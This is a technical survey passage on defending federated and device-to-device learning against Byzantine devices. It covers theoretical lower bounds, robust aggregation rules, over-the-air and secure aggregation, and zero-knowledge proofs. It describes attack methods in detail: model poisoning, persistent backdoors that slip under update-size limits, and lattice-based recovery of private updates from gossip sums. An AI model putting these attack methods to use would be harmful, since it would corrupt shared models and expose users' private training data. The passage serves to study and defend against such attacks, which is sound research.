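Suppose 100 cars train a model with a single weight. For 90 of them the error is $w^2/2$, which is smallest at 0. The other ten send gradients of $(w-10)^2/2$, which is smallest at 10. If all 100 cars are honest, the best shared model is 1. If the ten are attackers with made-up data, the best model for the honest cars is 0. A training algorithm receives the same messages in both cases, so it has to produce the same model. The safest choice is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 either way.

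Karimireddy and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general proof. If a share $\delta$ of the devices may be Byzantine and $\zeta^2$ caps the variance of the honest gradients, then for every algorithm there is a problem on which the final model $\hat w$ satisfies

$$\lVert \nabla F_H(\hat w)\rVert^2 \ge \frac{\delta\zeta^2}{4},$$

on average over any random choices the algorithm makes. In the example, $\delta=0.1$ and the construction uses $\zeta^2=10$, slightly above the actual variance of 9. The bound is therefore 0.25, which is the squared gradient at the compromise of 0.5.

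The proof does not depend on the details of the aggregation rule, so it covers every rule. Longer training does not help, and neither does worker momentum, because the ten cars disagree with the others in the same way in every round. Requesting gradients at other values of $w$ does not help either, because attackers can compute those from their made-up data too. Honest mountain drivers therefore cannot prove that their data are real by sending more gradients. To do better, an algorithm needs information from outside the updates, such as a trusted set of test images.

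### Heterogeneous data lower the breakdown point

This bound assumes that one number caps the variance of the honest gradients at every possible model. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, point out that even least-squares regression can violate this. In their example, one device has the gradient $w$ and another has the gradient 0, so the variance is $w^2/4$ and grows without limit. They therefore allow honest devices to disagree more where the average gradient is larger:

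$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert\nabla F_i(w)-\nabla F_H(w)\rVert^2\le G^2+B^2\lVert\nabla F_H(w)\rVert^2 .$$

$G^2$ bounds the disagreement at the best shared model, and $B^2$ limits how fast it can grow elsewhere. The two devices in the example satisfy the condition with $G=0$ and $B=1$.

Under this condition, Allouah and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee a finite error unless

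$$\frac{f}{n}<\frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

Below that limit, the squared gradient that an algorithm can guarantee is still at least

$$\frac14\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2 .$$

With 24 attackers among 100 devices, this is $0.12\,G^2$ if $B=0$ and $1.5\,G^2$ if $B^2=2$. When $B^2=2$, a 25th attacker removes the guarantee altogether, even though attackers are then only a quarter of the devices.

The proof again relies on two situations that look alike. In both, most devices have nearly flat error functions, so their error hardly changes with the choice of model. The error of one small group rises steeply away from one model, and the error of another small group rises steeply away from a different model. The first group is the attackers in one situation, and the second group is in the other. The honest small group determines the best model in each situation, and these two models can be very far apart.

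A lone device with unusual data is especially hard to protect. Suppose 98 of 99 honest cars have finished learning and send gradients of zero, while the last still has to learn about snowploughs and sends $g$. The average gradient is $g/99$, and $B^2$ has to be at least 98 to cover the disagreement between the cars' gradients. The breakdown point is then 1/100, so a single attacker among 100 devices removes the guarantee. The attacker only has to send $-g$, and the server can't tell from the updates whether $g$ or $-g$ is honest.

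If one model can fit every device's data, all honest gradients vanish at the same point, so $G=0$. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that large neural networks typically meet this condition, and prove that training can then reach the optimum despite attackers if $B^2$ is also small enough. As the honest gradients shrink together, attackers become easier to spot. The lone car example shows why $G=0$ is not enough on its own, since $B^2$ can be very large when only one device's data would still improve the model.

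In experiments, too, heterogeneity lowers the number of attackers a system can survive. Allouah and colleagues trained a simple digit classifier on ten honest devices, each with images of only one digit, and added between one and nine attackers. All the robust rules they tested failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of the devices. That would match the limit for $B^2=2$, but the best possible rule might have tolerated more attackers.

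### Mixing updates before aggregating

Robust rules work better when honest updates are similar, so one remedy is to average some updates first. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing, which shuffles the updates at random, divides them into groups of $s$, averages each group and applies a robust rule to the averages. This cuts the variance between the averages of honest groups by a factor of $s$. But one malicious update contaminates its whole group, so the share of malicious inputs to the rule can also rise by a factor of $s$. Karimireddy and colleagues found that groups of two worked well, raising accuracy under the mimic attack from 64 to 79 per cent for the coordinate-wise median and from 37 to 53 per cent for Krum.

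Bucketing is riskier in a small neighbourhood. Suppose a device holds six models, two of them malicious, and groups them at random into three pairs. The malicious models have a one in five chance of landing in the same pair. Otherwise they contaminate two of the three pairs, which is a majority.

Allouah and colleagues object in *Fixing by Mixing* that bucketing's guarantee holds only on average over the random groupings. Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, uses no randomness. It replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. If four honest devices send 0.9, 1.0, 1.15 and 1.3 and an attacker sends −20, each honest value becomes 1.0875, the honest average, while −20 becomes −4.24. The median of the mixed values is then 1.0875.

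If the original rule has robustness coefficient $\kappa$, the combination has a coefficient of at most

$$\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1).$$

With one attacker among 100 devices, this lowers the proved coefficient for the median from 4.08 to 0.41, but with ten attackers it raises the coefficient slightly, from 5.06 to 5.39. The formula guarantees an improvement only when attackers are rare, though experiments also show gains when they are much more common.

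In those experiments, four of 17 devices were malicious and the digit data differed strongly between devices. The table gives accuracy under the worst of five attacks. Without attackers, accuracy was 98 per cent.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
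| Trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |

These figures use the best accuracy reached at any point in training, so they may overstate how well all the methods perform. Even so, mixing leaves an accuracy loss of at least 19 percentage points. Mixing also requires an estimate of $f$ and, like Krum, compares every pair of updates.

Mixing also does little against attackers whose updates stay among the honest values, because it averages those updates into everyone else's. In the earlier example with two attackers among seven devices, mixing moves the median from −0.20 to −0.26, farther from the honest average of 0.10.

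### Does a reliable filter leave anything to learn?

Raynal and Troncoso argue that robustness and learning conflict in principle. They describe one game in which a device must decide whether an update it receives is benign or malicious, and another in which it must produce a nearly optimal model from its own data alone. They define a device's learning potential as the gap between what it can achieve alone and what it could achieve with everyone's data.

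For rules that accept an update if it lies within a distance $\delta$ of some reference point, the argument runs as follows:

1. A perfect filter accepts every update that helps learning and rejects every update that harms it.
2. A device with such a filter could make up candidate updates and keep those that the filter accepts.
3. By applying them, it could reach the best model without receiving anything from other devices.
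4. A device that still needs others therefore cannot have a perfect filter, and an attacker can find harmful updates that it accepts.
5. The limit $\delta$ applies to honest and malicious updates alike. Over $\tau$ rounds, an attacker can move the model by up to $\delta\tau$, and lowering $\delta$ to prevent this also slows honest learning.

Other rules judge an update by testing how well the resulting model performs. A device can test models reliably only if its data represent the whole task, but then it could also train a good model alone. A device whose data lack snowploughs could learn a lot from the mountain car but cannot check that car's updates. Raynal and Troncoso conclude that the devices with the most to gain from collaboration are the worst at judging updates.

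A test of the claim about distance used 20 devices, two of them malicious, with self-centred clipping, Multi-Krum and RoFL, which caps the length of updates. The attackers tried to drive every weight to zero. When devices held different digits, the honest devices failed to learn within 50 passes over the data under any of the rules. When devices held similar data, the models did learn, but their weights still moved slowly towards zero.

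Changing the limit in self-centred clipping had the predicted effect. At $\delta=0.5$ the attack made little progress, but the devices learned nothing even without an attack. At $\delta=5$ they learned quickly without an attack, but an attack took control of their models within 50 passes. Attackers could also manipulate a limit set automatically from the spread of neighbours' models, and the Dissensus attack nearly tripled it.

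An average error rate can be misleading. When Raynal and Troncoso reproduced an earlier study on diabetes data, with two malicious devices among ten, the error rate was 32 per cent, as good as the earlier study's best result. But the models predicted "no diabetes" for every patient, and most patients in the test data did not have the disease. In a driving task with one malicious car among 11, the models trained with Multi-Krum and RoFL always predicted a steering angle of zero. The steering error was more than twice that of the original study, but Raynal and Troncoso trained for only a tenth as long, which may explain part of the difference.

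In an experiment on rules that test behaviour, one of ten devices received varying amounts of data. With a representative tenth of the training images, the device accepted 32 or 37 per cent of harmful updates, depending on the rule. All the participants were honest, and "harmful" meant that an update scored worse than the threshold when tested on the full dataset. Many of these updates may have been only slightly harmful. A crude attack would be easier to detect, but an attacker who knew the test could evade it better than these accidentally harmful updates did.

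#### Where the argument holds

The weakest part of the argument is the move from an imperfect filter to an ineffective defence. The theorem about distance applies only to a filter that makes no mistakes, whereas a robust rule is supposed to limit harm, not eliminate it. Allouah and colleagues prove in *Robust Distributed Learning* that gradient descent with a server and a rule of coefficient $\kappa$ has an average squared gradient that approaches at most

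$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2},$$

provided that $\kappa B^2<1$. This limit does not grow with the number of rounds. The distance $\delta\tau$ is the farthest that attackers could push if nothing pushed back, but honest gradients usually do push back as the model gets worse. Raynal and Troncoso themselves add that limiting the size of steps without controlling their direction is unsound "without further assumptions". An honest majority with sufficiently similar data is such an assumption.

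A device that can recognise a good update also can't necessarily produce one. Searching at random for a useful change to a million weights would take impossibly long, and Raynal and Troncoso acknowledge that this step is inefficient. A filter can compare an update with those from other devices, as Multi-Krum does, but in the learning game a device has only its own data. A device that filters well with help from an honest majority might therefore be unable to learn the task alone.

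Testing a model also takes less data than training one. With 400 representative images, which might be far too few to train a model, a device can estimate the model's error rate with a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points, however many weights the model has. Getting representative images is harder than getting enough of them. A device cannot tell from city photographs, however many it has, whether an update about snowploughs is genuine, and on this point Raynal and Troncoso's conclusion agrees with the lower bounds. Raynal and Troncoso did not test combinations of distance and behaviour, or nearest-neighbour mixing.

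### When plain averaging does better

Robust rules are designed for attackers who can send anything. If attackers can only change the labels on their data, these rules may do more harm than good. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) proved this for learning with a server in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*.

Suppose a share $\delta$ of devices has false labels but runs the correct software. If $h$ is the average honest gradient and $p$ is the average poisoned one, the plain mean is $(1-\delta)h+\delta p$, so its error is $\delta(p-h)$. Let $A$ be the largest distance between any poisoned gradient and $h$, and $\xi$ the largest distance between any honest gradient and $h$. The persistent error in training, measured as a squared gradient, is then of the order of

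$$\delta^2A^2\ \text{ for the mean}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \rho^2\xi^2\ \text{ for a robust rule}.$$

Here $\rho$ measures the rule's worst error relative to $\xi$. It is at least the smaller of $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ and 1. With a tenth of the devices poisoned, $\rho$ is at least 0.125, so the mean has the better bound whenever $A$ is below $1.25\,\xi$. The trimmed mean's error grows like $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$. If $\delta=0.4$ and $A=\xi$, that is 25 times the mean's error, ignoring constants.

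False labels cannot produce arbitrarily large gradients in a standard classifier with inputs of normal size. If each honest device holds data from only one class, its gradient may be as far from the average as a poisoned one, so $A$ and $\xi$ are similar. A robust rule then discards or shrinks useful honest updates and adds little protection.

Peng and colleagues compared plain averaging with robust rules when one of ten devices was poisoned and labelled 0 as 9, 1 as 8 and so on. For a simple digit classifier, plain averaging was clearly worse than robust rules when the devices held similar data, and two robust methods did best when the data differed moderately. When every device held a separate class, plain averaging was the best method, but no method could have learned the poisoned device's class correctly because no other device had that class.

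*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, January 2026) extends the result to networks without a server. If the gossip weights leave the network-wide mean unchanged, as Metropolis weights do, the persistent error is again of the order of $\delta^2A^2$, where $\delta$ is the poisoned share of the whole network. For a class of robust rules that includes the trimmed mean and IOS, the best possible worst-case error is of the order of $\delta_{\max}^2\xi^2$ when $A$ and $\xi$ are similar. Here $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest poisoned share among the models that any honest device combines.

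The difference can be large. If one device in 1,000 is poisoned and some honest device with ten neighbours has one poisoned neighbour, then $\delta=0.001$ and $\delta_{\max}=1/11$. This makes $(\delta_{\max}/\delta)^2$ about 8,000, though the figure compares worst cases and again ignores constants.

Weighted averaging also has an advantage when poisoned devices separate honest ones. In a line of devices, a poisoned device in the middle still averages and passes on what it receives, because its software works correctly. A robust rule may reject its messages and cut the line in two. Peng and colleagues' guarantees for robust rules require the honest devices to be well connected to one another and the local share of poisoned devices to be small, while the guarantee for the weighted mean requires neither.

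In tests on three networks of ten devices, each network had one poisoned device. When every device held separate classes, weighted averaging was the best method or among the best. When the devices held similar data, several robust rules did as well or better.

The result therefore holds under narrow conditions:

- Poisoned devices have false labels but otherwise follow the protocol, including the correct gossip weights.
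- Their gradients are not much farther from the honest average than those of unusual honest devices.
- In a network without a server, poisoned devices make up a smaller share of the whole network than of some honest device's neighbourhood, or the honest devices are too poorly connected for robust rules to work.
- The aim is to preserve overall performance. The bounds do not rule out a backdoor on rare inputs.

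The 2026 proof also assumes that devices compute gradients on their full datasets. The guarantee fails if even one attacker can forge updates, because that attacker can set a plain average to any value. Plain averaging is therefore reasonable only where something else prevents participants from altering the software or sending false messages.

### What honest minorities lose

Robust aggregation rules can exclude honest devices even when nobody attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier on 20 honest devices, with each digit rarer than the one before. The table gives the classifier's overall accuracy.

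| Rule | Similar data | Different data | Different data, groups of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 95.6% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 97.3% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

When devices held different data, models trained with Krum or either of the two medians learned only the two or three most common digits. An accuracy of 80 or 90 per cent hides this failure because the other digits were rare. The results do not include the error for each device or digit, which would measure the harm to minorities more directly.

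Allouah and colleagues' definition of robustness can even require this exclusion. In the 100-car example, a rule that tolerates ten attackers must match the 90 cars that agree exactly, because they may be the only honest ones. The ten mountain cars then have no effect, and the model ends up at 0, whereas plain averaging would give 1. If the operator instead used a trimmed mean with $f=5$, five of the ten unusual gradients would remain and the model would settle at 0.56. The operator's choice of $f$ therefore also determines how large an honest minority can be excluded.

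In a D2D network, a minority device's neighbours can reject its model because it is too far from theirs, and the device can reject their models for the same reason. As a result, the mountain car learns little about cyclists and the city cars learn nothing about snowploughs.

Shortening unusual updates instead of discarding them can reduce this harm. Centred clipping, which does this, kept its accuracy in the experiment above, and under the mimic attack it reached 92 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for plain averaging. It lets each unusual device keep a limited influence on the model, but attackers can have the same influence. The proof that Karimireddy and colleagues cite for it applies only when at most 10 per cent of devices are Byzantine, and it requires a suitable clipping limit, which depends on how much the honest devices differ.

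## Poisoning when individual updates cannot be inspected

The rules described so far compare, shorten or discard individual updates, so the receiver has to see each one. Over-the-air computation and secure aggregation both prevent this. Over-the-air computation saves bandwidth by having devices transmit at the same moment, so the receiver gets only the sum of their signals. Secure aggregation protects privacy with cryptography that reveals only the sum of the updates. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) supports this privacy concern by pointing to attacks that reconstruct a client's training data from its gradients.

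### Why a sum is not enough

In the earlier example, four honest devices send 0.9, 1.0, 1.15 and 1.3 and an attacker sends −20. The sum is −15.65, the same as if five devices had each sent −3.13. The median is 1.0 in the first case and −3.13 in the second, so it cannot be calculated from the sum alone. The same is true of the trimmed mean and Krum. Clipping still works if each device shortens its own update before sending it, but an attacker will not do so voluntarily.

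### Attacks on signals that add in the air

For the signals to add up to a useful average, they have to arrive at matching strengths. Yao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Resilient Over-the-Air Federated Learning under Zero-Trust Architecture*, describe the usual method, channel inversion. If the channel multiplies device $k$'s signal by $c_k$, the device first multiplies its gradient $g_k$ by $\zeta\alpha_k/c_k$, where $\alpha_k$ is its weight in the average. The receiver gets

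$$y=\sum_k c_k\,\frac{\zeta\alpha_k}{c_k}\,g_k+z=\zeta\sum_k\alpha_k g_k+z,$$

where $z$ is radio noise. Dividing by $\zeta$ gives the weighted average plus an error of $z/\zeta$. The common scale $\zeta$ has to be low enough for the device with the weakest channel to reach it, and a lower scale means more noise. Devices whose signal has faded badly therefore stay silent for that round.

An attacker can ignore this scaling. Suppose all transmitters have a maximum strength of 1, the weakest honest device has a channel gain of 0.2 and the attacker has a channel gain of 1.0. Honest signals arrive at a strength of at most 0.2, while the attacker's can arrive at 1.0, which gives it the influence of five honest devices. In the cell that Yao and colleagues simulate, distance alone makes a signal from 150 metres away arrive about 3.8 times as strongly as one from 500 metres. Transmitter power limits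 the attack, whereas a digital message can contain any number. Fading changes this limit from round to round, and noise can hide a small poisoned shift.

*BEV-SGD* (2021) also finds channel inversion weak against Byzantine devices and proposes that every device transmit at full power. An update from an honest device with a channel gain of 0.5 would then arrive at a strength of 0.5 instead of 0.2. This offsets some of the attack, but Yao and colleagues object that the method does not filter any updates. Transmitting at full power also gives nearby devices more weight than distant ones.

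One robust rule can run on sums if the receiver collects several of them. The Weiszfeld algorithm finds the geometric median by repeatedly averaging the updates, each weighted by one over its distance from the current estimate $v$:

$$v\leftarrow\frac{\sum_k x_k/\lVert x_k-v\rVert}{\sum_k 1/\lVert x_k-v\rVert}.$$

At $v=1.05$, the honest value 1.3 has a weight of 4 and the value −20 has a weight of 0.05. The numerator and denominator are both sums, so the radio channel can add them. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) use this method in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Machine Learning via Over-the-Air Computation* and report good results in simulation. But the receiver cannot tell from the sums whether an attacker has given itself the correct weight.

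In D2D networks, a device can adjust its signal for one receiver, but a broadcast reaches each neighbour over a different channel, so no single adjustment suits them all.

### Comparing the sums of groups

The more common remedy is to split the devices into groups. Sifaou and Li form the groups at random and give each its own time slot in *Robust Federated Learning via Over-The-Air Computation* (2021). The server then applies a robust rule to the groups' sums. *Over-The-Air Federated Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (Sifaou and Li, 2022) adds a resampling step before the robust rule to handle heterogeneous data.

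Grouping uses some of the bandwidth that over-the-air computation saves. A median of group sums needs more than twice as many groups as attackers, because each attacker may spoil a different group. With six attackers among 40 devices, at least 13 groups are needed. Each group takes one slot, so a round takes at least 13 slots, compared with one for a single sum and 40 for separate updates. With fewer groups, each group is larger and more likely to contain an attacker. If the 40 devices form five random groups of eight, a given group has only a 24 per cent chance of containing no attacker.

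Yao and colleagues designed FedSAC (federated learning with secure adaptive clustering) to work with fewer groups. Its server holds a small, clean dataset and rejects any group whose sum points in too different a direction from the server's own gradient. After ten rounds of observation, each round runs as follows:

1. The server updates every device's reputation, which rises when the server accepts the device's group and falls when it rejects the group.
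2. It marks the devices with the lowest reputations as Byzantine and gives them zero weight. The number it marks is the number of attackers, which it has to know.
3. It chooses weights for the other devices, favouring large gradients and good channels but keeping each device's long-run contribution above a minimum.
4. It sorts the devices by channel strength relative to weight and fills the groups in that order. The marked devices come last, so they end up together.
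5. The groups transmit in turn, and the server combines the sums it accepts.

The server isolates a marked attacker instead of relying on the zero weight, because the attacker can still transmit. Sorting also reduces noise, because the weakest channel in a group sets that group's scale. With channels of 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.0 and equal weights, pairing neighbours in the list gives a total noise proportional to $1/0.2^2+1/0.9^2\approx26$, compared with about 36 when 0.2 is paired with 0.9 and 0.3 with 1.0.

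The convergence result assumes that the gradient can be small only near the lowest loss $F^*$, with $\mu$ measuring how strictly this holds. It also assumes that the gradients in accepted groups lie within $\delta$ of the true one. If accepted groups hold a share $a$ of the total weight and their combined noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the argument gives

$$\mathbb{E}[F(w_T)]-F^*\le(1-\mu\eta a)^T\,(F(w_0)-F^*)+\frac{\delta^2}{2\mu}+\frac{L\eta\sigma^2}{2\mu a}.$$

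Yao and colleagues state a lower limit than the bound above because they also subtract a term based on the largest possible gradient. This subtraction is invalid because actual gradients may be smaller, so the bound above omits the term. A smaller learning rate $\eta$ reduces the part of the bound due to noise, but the part due to heterogeneous data remains however long training lasts.

In the simulations, each of 40 devices held images of a single class. Six attackers reversed the honest gradients, sent random ones or flipped their labels. On CIFAR-10, FedSAC was 6.2, 7.1 and 5.9 per cent more accurate than random grouping under the three attacks, and needed 54 to 67.5 per cent fewer rounds to reach the same accuracy. On handwritten digits, the largest gain was about 4.5 per cent, and FedSAC's accuracy was close to that of training without attackers or noise.

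Yao and colleagues also compared the methods on digits with a fixed total of 6,400 slots. FedSAC did best with two groups, and random grouping did best with five. Each group uses one slot per round, so two groups allow 3,200 rounds and five allow 1,280, whereas sending 40 separate updates per round would allow only 160. But with two groups of 20, even perfect sorting leaves the six attackers in a group with 14 honest devices, and the server loses those honest updates for that round.

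FedSAC relies on a trusted server with clean data, which a D2D network may lack. Devices also report the lengths of their own gradients, so an attacker could exaggerate its length to be given more weight. Yao and colleagues argue that reputation will eventually expose every attacker, because the server rejects an attacker's groups more often than an honest device's. They add that a device that behaves too well to be exposed this way should no longer count as Byzantine. That does not hold for backdoor attacks, which can do harm through updates that look ordinary, and which they did not test. *Detecting and Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in OTA-FL Systems* (2026) proposes a separate two-stage scheme for backdoors.

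### Cryptographic sums and proofs about hidden updates

Secure aggregation usually hides each update behind a mask, and the masks cancel when the updates are added. Suppose devices A, B and C hold the updates 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. A and B agree on the secret number 50, which A adds and B subtracts. A and C do the same with −30, and B and C with 20. The server receives 20.9, −29.0 and 11.1. It can learn little from any one of these, but they add up to the correct total, 3.0. Real systems use much larger random numbers and can remove the masks of devices that drop out.

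Here, unlike with radio signals, devices could in principle compute a median or Krum without revealing the updates, but Lycklama and colleagues consider the overhead of the general methods for this prohibitive. Filters with less overhead can leak the updates they are meant to hide. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined one such filter, ShieldFL, in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks*. ShieldFL has two servers compare encrypted gradients, but it hides all the gradients with the same random noise, so a malicious client that knows its own gradient can work out everyone else's.

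RoFL still sums the updates but limits their size. Each client sends its update in a form that it cannot later change and that the server can add to the others without seeing the update. The client attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing the update, that every weight in it or its total length is below a limit. The server also checks that the masks cancel, because a client with inconsistent masks could otherwise change the sum arbitrarily.

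A proof that an update's total length is within a limit must also limit each weight, because cryptographic arithmetic wraps around to zero at a fixed number. If that number is 101, the update (10, 1) has a squared length of 100 + 1 = 101, which counts as zero.

The table's figures are for an update of 262,000 weights on a 16-core cloud machine. A two-core client took about three times as long to create the full proofs.

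| Limit | Client creates proof | Server verifies one client | Upload per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight, all checked | 154 s | about 19 s | 51 MB |
| Every weight, random sample checked | 9 s | 3 s | about 51 MB |
| Total length | 157 s | about 20 s | 75 MB |

Sampling works because the server chooses which weights to check after the client has sealed them. Lycklama and colleagues assume that a harmful update exceeds the limit in at least 0.5 per cent of its weights. Under that assumption, checking about 3,700 weights misses a harmful update less than once in 100 million times. However, a single oversized weight would escape detection about 99 times in 100.

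In a full training run with 48 clients and 273,000 weights, secure aggregation alone reached 86 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and took 21 seconds per round. Adding sampled proofs gave 85 per cent accuracy and took 131 seconds per round. With proofs of total length on compressed updates, accuracy was 82 per cent and a round took 208 seconds. RoFL uses a server. If a phone instead verified the proofs of ten neighbours itself, at the speed measured for sampled proofs, it would need about 30 seconds per round, even with the cloud machine's processor.

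### What a bounded update can still do

A valid RoFL proof shows that an update is small, but not that the client computed it honestly. Lycklama and colleagues tested which attacks remain possible when updates are limited to 1.5 times the median length. Without a limit, one client selected in a single round could plant a backdoor by enlarging its update 30 or 100 times, but the limit stopped this attack.

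It did not stop a client that took part in every round and targeted rare inputs. An attack that made the model classify European-style sevens as ones reached a 50 per cent success rate after 75 rounds, with one attacker among the 30 clients in each round. An attack that made the model classify one airline's planes as trucks took 500 rounds, with one attacker among 40. Backdoors on common inputs succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time, but adding an artificial trigger to such inputs made them behave like rare ones and raised the success rate by more than 85 per cent for digits and 25 per cent for photographs.

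Lycklama and colleagues consider the persistent attack unlikely because a large service selects clients at random. D2D learning has no such selection, so its normal setting is close to the one in which RoFL's limit protects least.

*DeSA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for device-to-device networks in which no device trusts another. Each device proves that it carried out the prescribed training, and further proofs cover the aggregation. One-time masks hide the updates and cancel according to which devices are linked and trust one another. The protocol combines several proofs into one. Wang and colleagues report that verifying the combined proof takes much less time than verifying the proofs separately, and that the model remains accurate despite malicious devices.

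A proof of training rules out forged updates, including small ones that RoFL would accept, but it does not establish that the training data are accurate. The car owner who labels cyclists as empty road can run the prescribed training on those labels and pass. The proof therefore limits attackers to poisoning their training data, and Peng and colleagues found that plain averaging can be a reasonable choice against such attacks under certain conditions.

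If the proof that a value is in range is separate from the value's encryption, an attacker can prove that 34 lies between 0 and 255 and then encrypt 100,000. *zk-DEAP* (Ramanan, Haldeman and Apthorpe, 2026) addresses this with a serverless protocol that ties the proof to the encrypted value. In the fastest of its three versions, creating a proof takes 2.2 milliseconds and checking one takes 1.2, so the proofs add about 0.15 seconds to a round with 100 participants.

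These timings are for a single number per participant. Ramanan and colleagues estimate 3.4 seconds for 1,000 weights, but that covers only one device's own proofs and those of one other participant. At the measured speed, checking the proofs of all 99 others would take nearly two minutes for 1,000 weights and more than a day for a million, although checking proofs in batches should be much faster. The protocol also fixes its participants during a setup of about a minute, so it suits a factory better than a road, where vehicles come and go. They acknowledge that a loose limit still admits malicious values.

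### Recovering the hidden updates

Secure aggregation is supposed to give privacy in return for these restrictions. *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation in Decentralized Networks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the usual aim that no user should learn anything beyond the intended sum, even by colluding with a limited number of others. Gossip on a sparse network produces a different sum at each device, and *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation over Regular Graphs* (2026), by the same group, describes secure aggregation with such limited links as largely unexplored.

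Devices that combine different sums can recover the individual values. Suppose three colluding devices learn that $a+b=1.9$, $a+c=2.05$ and $b+c=2.15$. Then $a=(1.9+2.05-2.15)/2=0.9$. A device with only one honest neighbour needs only its own average, from which it can subtract the contributions it knows.

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When Topology Betrays Privacy*, extended this to cases in which the colluders do not know the averaging weights. The colluders follow the protocol and only pool what they receive. After they subtract their own contributions, they have

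$$Y=WX,$$

where $Y$ holds the remaining sums, $X$ the honest models and $W$ the unknown weights. Gossip weights are simple fractions, so multiplying by a common denominator turns them into small whole numbers. The same small numbers combine every one of the thousands of entries in the models. The attack searches for whole-number combinations of the sums that cancel, and uses them to narrow down the possible columns of $W$. Lattice reduction, a standard tool for breaking codes, then finds the candidates with the smallest entries. The colluders discard those that contradict what they know about the network, solve for $X$ and try to reconstruct the training data.

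Yu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each of several small random networks. The candidates included all the true weights in 98 per cent of trials with six colluders among ten devices, and in 72 per cent with 14 among 20. The colluders would still have to identify the true weights among the candidates, which numbered about 1,500 on average in the ten-device case. Knowing which devices are linked rules out many false candidates, and some of the remaining false ones still yielded recognisable images. Gradients recovered with the correct weights matched the originals almost exactly.

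The attack needs at least as many colluders as honest devices in the part of the network it targets, and robust aggregation would also have failed with that share of colluders. It recovers exact updates only in the first round, when all devices start from the same known model. In later rounds, it recovers the models that devices send, but not how much each model changed during local training.

If each device adds noise to its update before aggregation, the attack still recovers the noisy update, so privacy depends on how much noise the device added. Adding noise to the sums prevented full recovery, but a modified attack still found 25 to 50 per cent of the true weight columns. Linking every device to every other with equal weights defeats the attack because all the colluders then receive the same sum, but short-range D2D links cannot provide the dense communication this requires.

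## Defences that judge neighbours by data, history or tests

A rule that only compares updates with one another cannot distinguish an attacker with made-up data from an honest device with unusual data. To do better, a device needs other information. It can compare updates with a trusted dataset, keep a record of how each neighbour has behaved, or test the models it receives.

### What a fair evaluation includes

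*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences against poisoning and found six common flaws in their experiments. About 30 per cent of the papers used only MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that Khan and colleagues call intrinsically robust, and 40 per cent relied on simple attacks. Tests that Zhang and colleagues ran for their defence, EnCAgg, show that using MNIST alone can make even plain averaging, which has no defence, look robust. With 10 per cent of clients malicious, the attack from *A Little Is Enough* left plain averaging at 97 per cent accuracy on MNIST but cut its accuracy from 82 to 37 per cent on CIFAR-10.

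A defence can also lower a model's accuracy. In the same tests without an attack, the coordinate-wise median reached only 62 per cent on CIFAR-10, 20 points less than plain averaging. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) therefore calls for metrics that include the model's usefulness, and for realistic numbers of attackers and mixed forms of heterogeneity. It also reports that commercial systems rarely adopt the defences researchers propose.

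The attackers' positions in a D2D network also matter, as tests of BALANCE with relocated attackers showed. A convincing evaluation therefore needs an attacker who knows the defence, malicious devices placed where they can do harm, heterogeneous data, and a measurement of accuracy without an attack.

### Comparing updates with trusted data

In *FLTrust* (2020), the server holds a small, clean dataset and trains on it in every round. The resulting update $g_0$ serves as a reference. Each device's update $g_i$ gets a trust score based on the cosine of the angle between the two:

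$$T_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{g_i\cdot g_0}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert}\right).$$

The score is 1 if the updates point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles or point in opposing directions. The server then rescales every update to the length of its own and averages them by score:

$$g=\frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i .$$

Suppose a model has two weights and the server's update is (1, 0). Two honest devices send (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), which both score 0.8 and average to (0.8, 0). If an attacker sends (−20, 0), that update scores 0 and has no effect. If the attacker sends (6, 8), the server shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8) and gives it a score of 0.6. This pushes the model sideways by changing the average to (0.75, 0.22). No other direction would push it much further sideways, because updates closer to a right angle with the server's update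 get less weight.

The method limits each attacker's influence without an estimate of how many attackers there are, and it doesn't need an honest majority. However, its reference must point in the right direction. The proof assumes that the server's examples are a random sample of the data the model should learn from, so that their average gradient approaches the true gradient as the sample grows.

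Even with a server, FLTrust has had mixed results. It limited the damage in experiments by Mouri and colleagues, but Zhang and colleagues found large drops in accuracy on CIFAR-10. With only 10 per cent of clients malicious, accuracy fell from 81 per cent to 56 per cent under *A Little Is Enough* and to 53 per cent under Min-Max. With 60 per cent malicious, it was about 20 per cent under both attacks. Clients in the Zhang study computed each update from a single batch of images, which makes the directions of honest updates noisy and may have helped the attackers.

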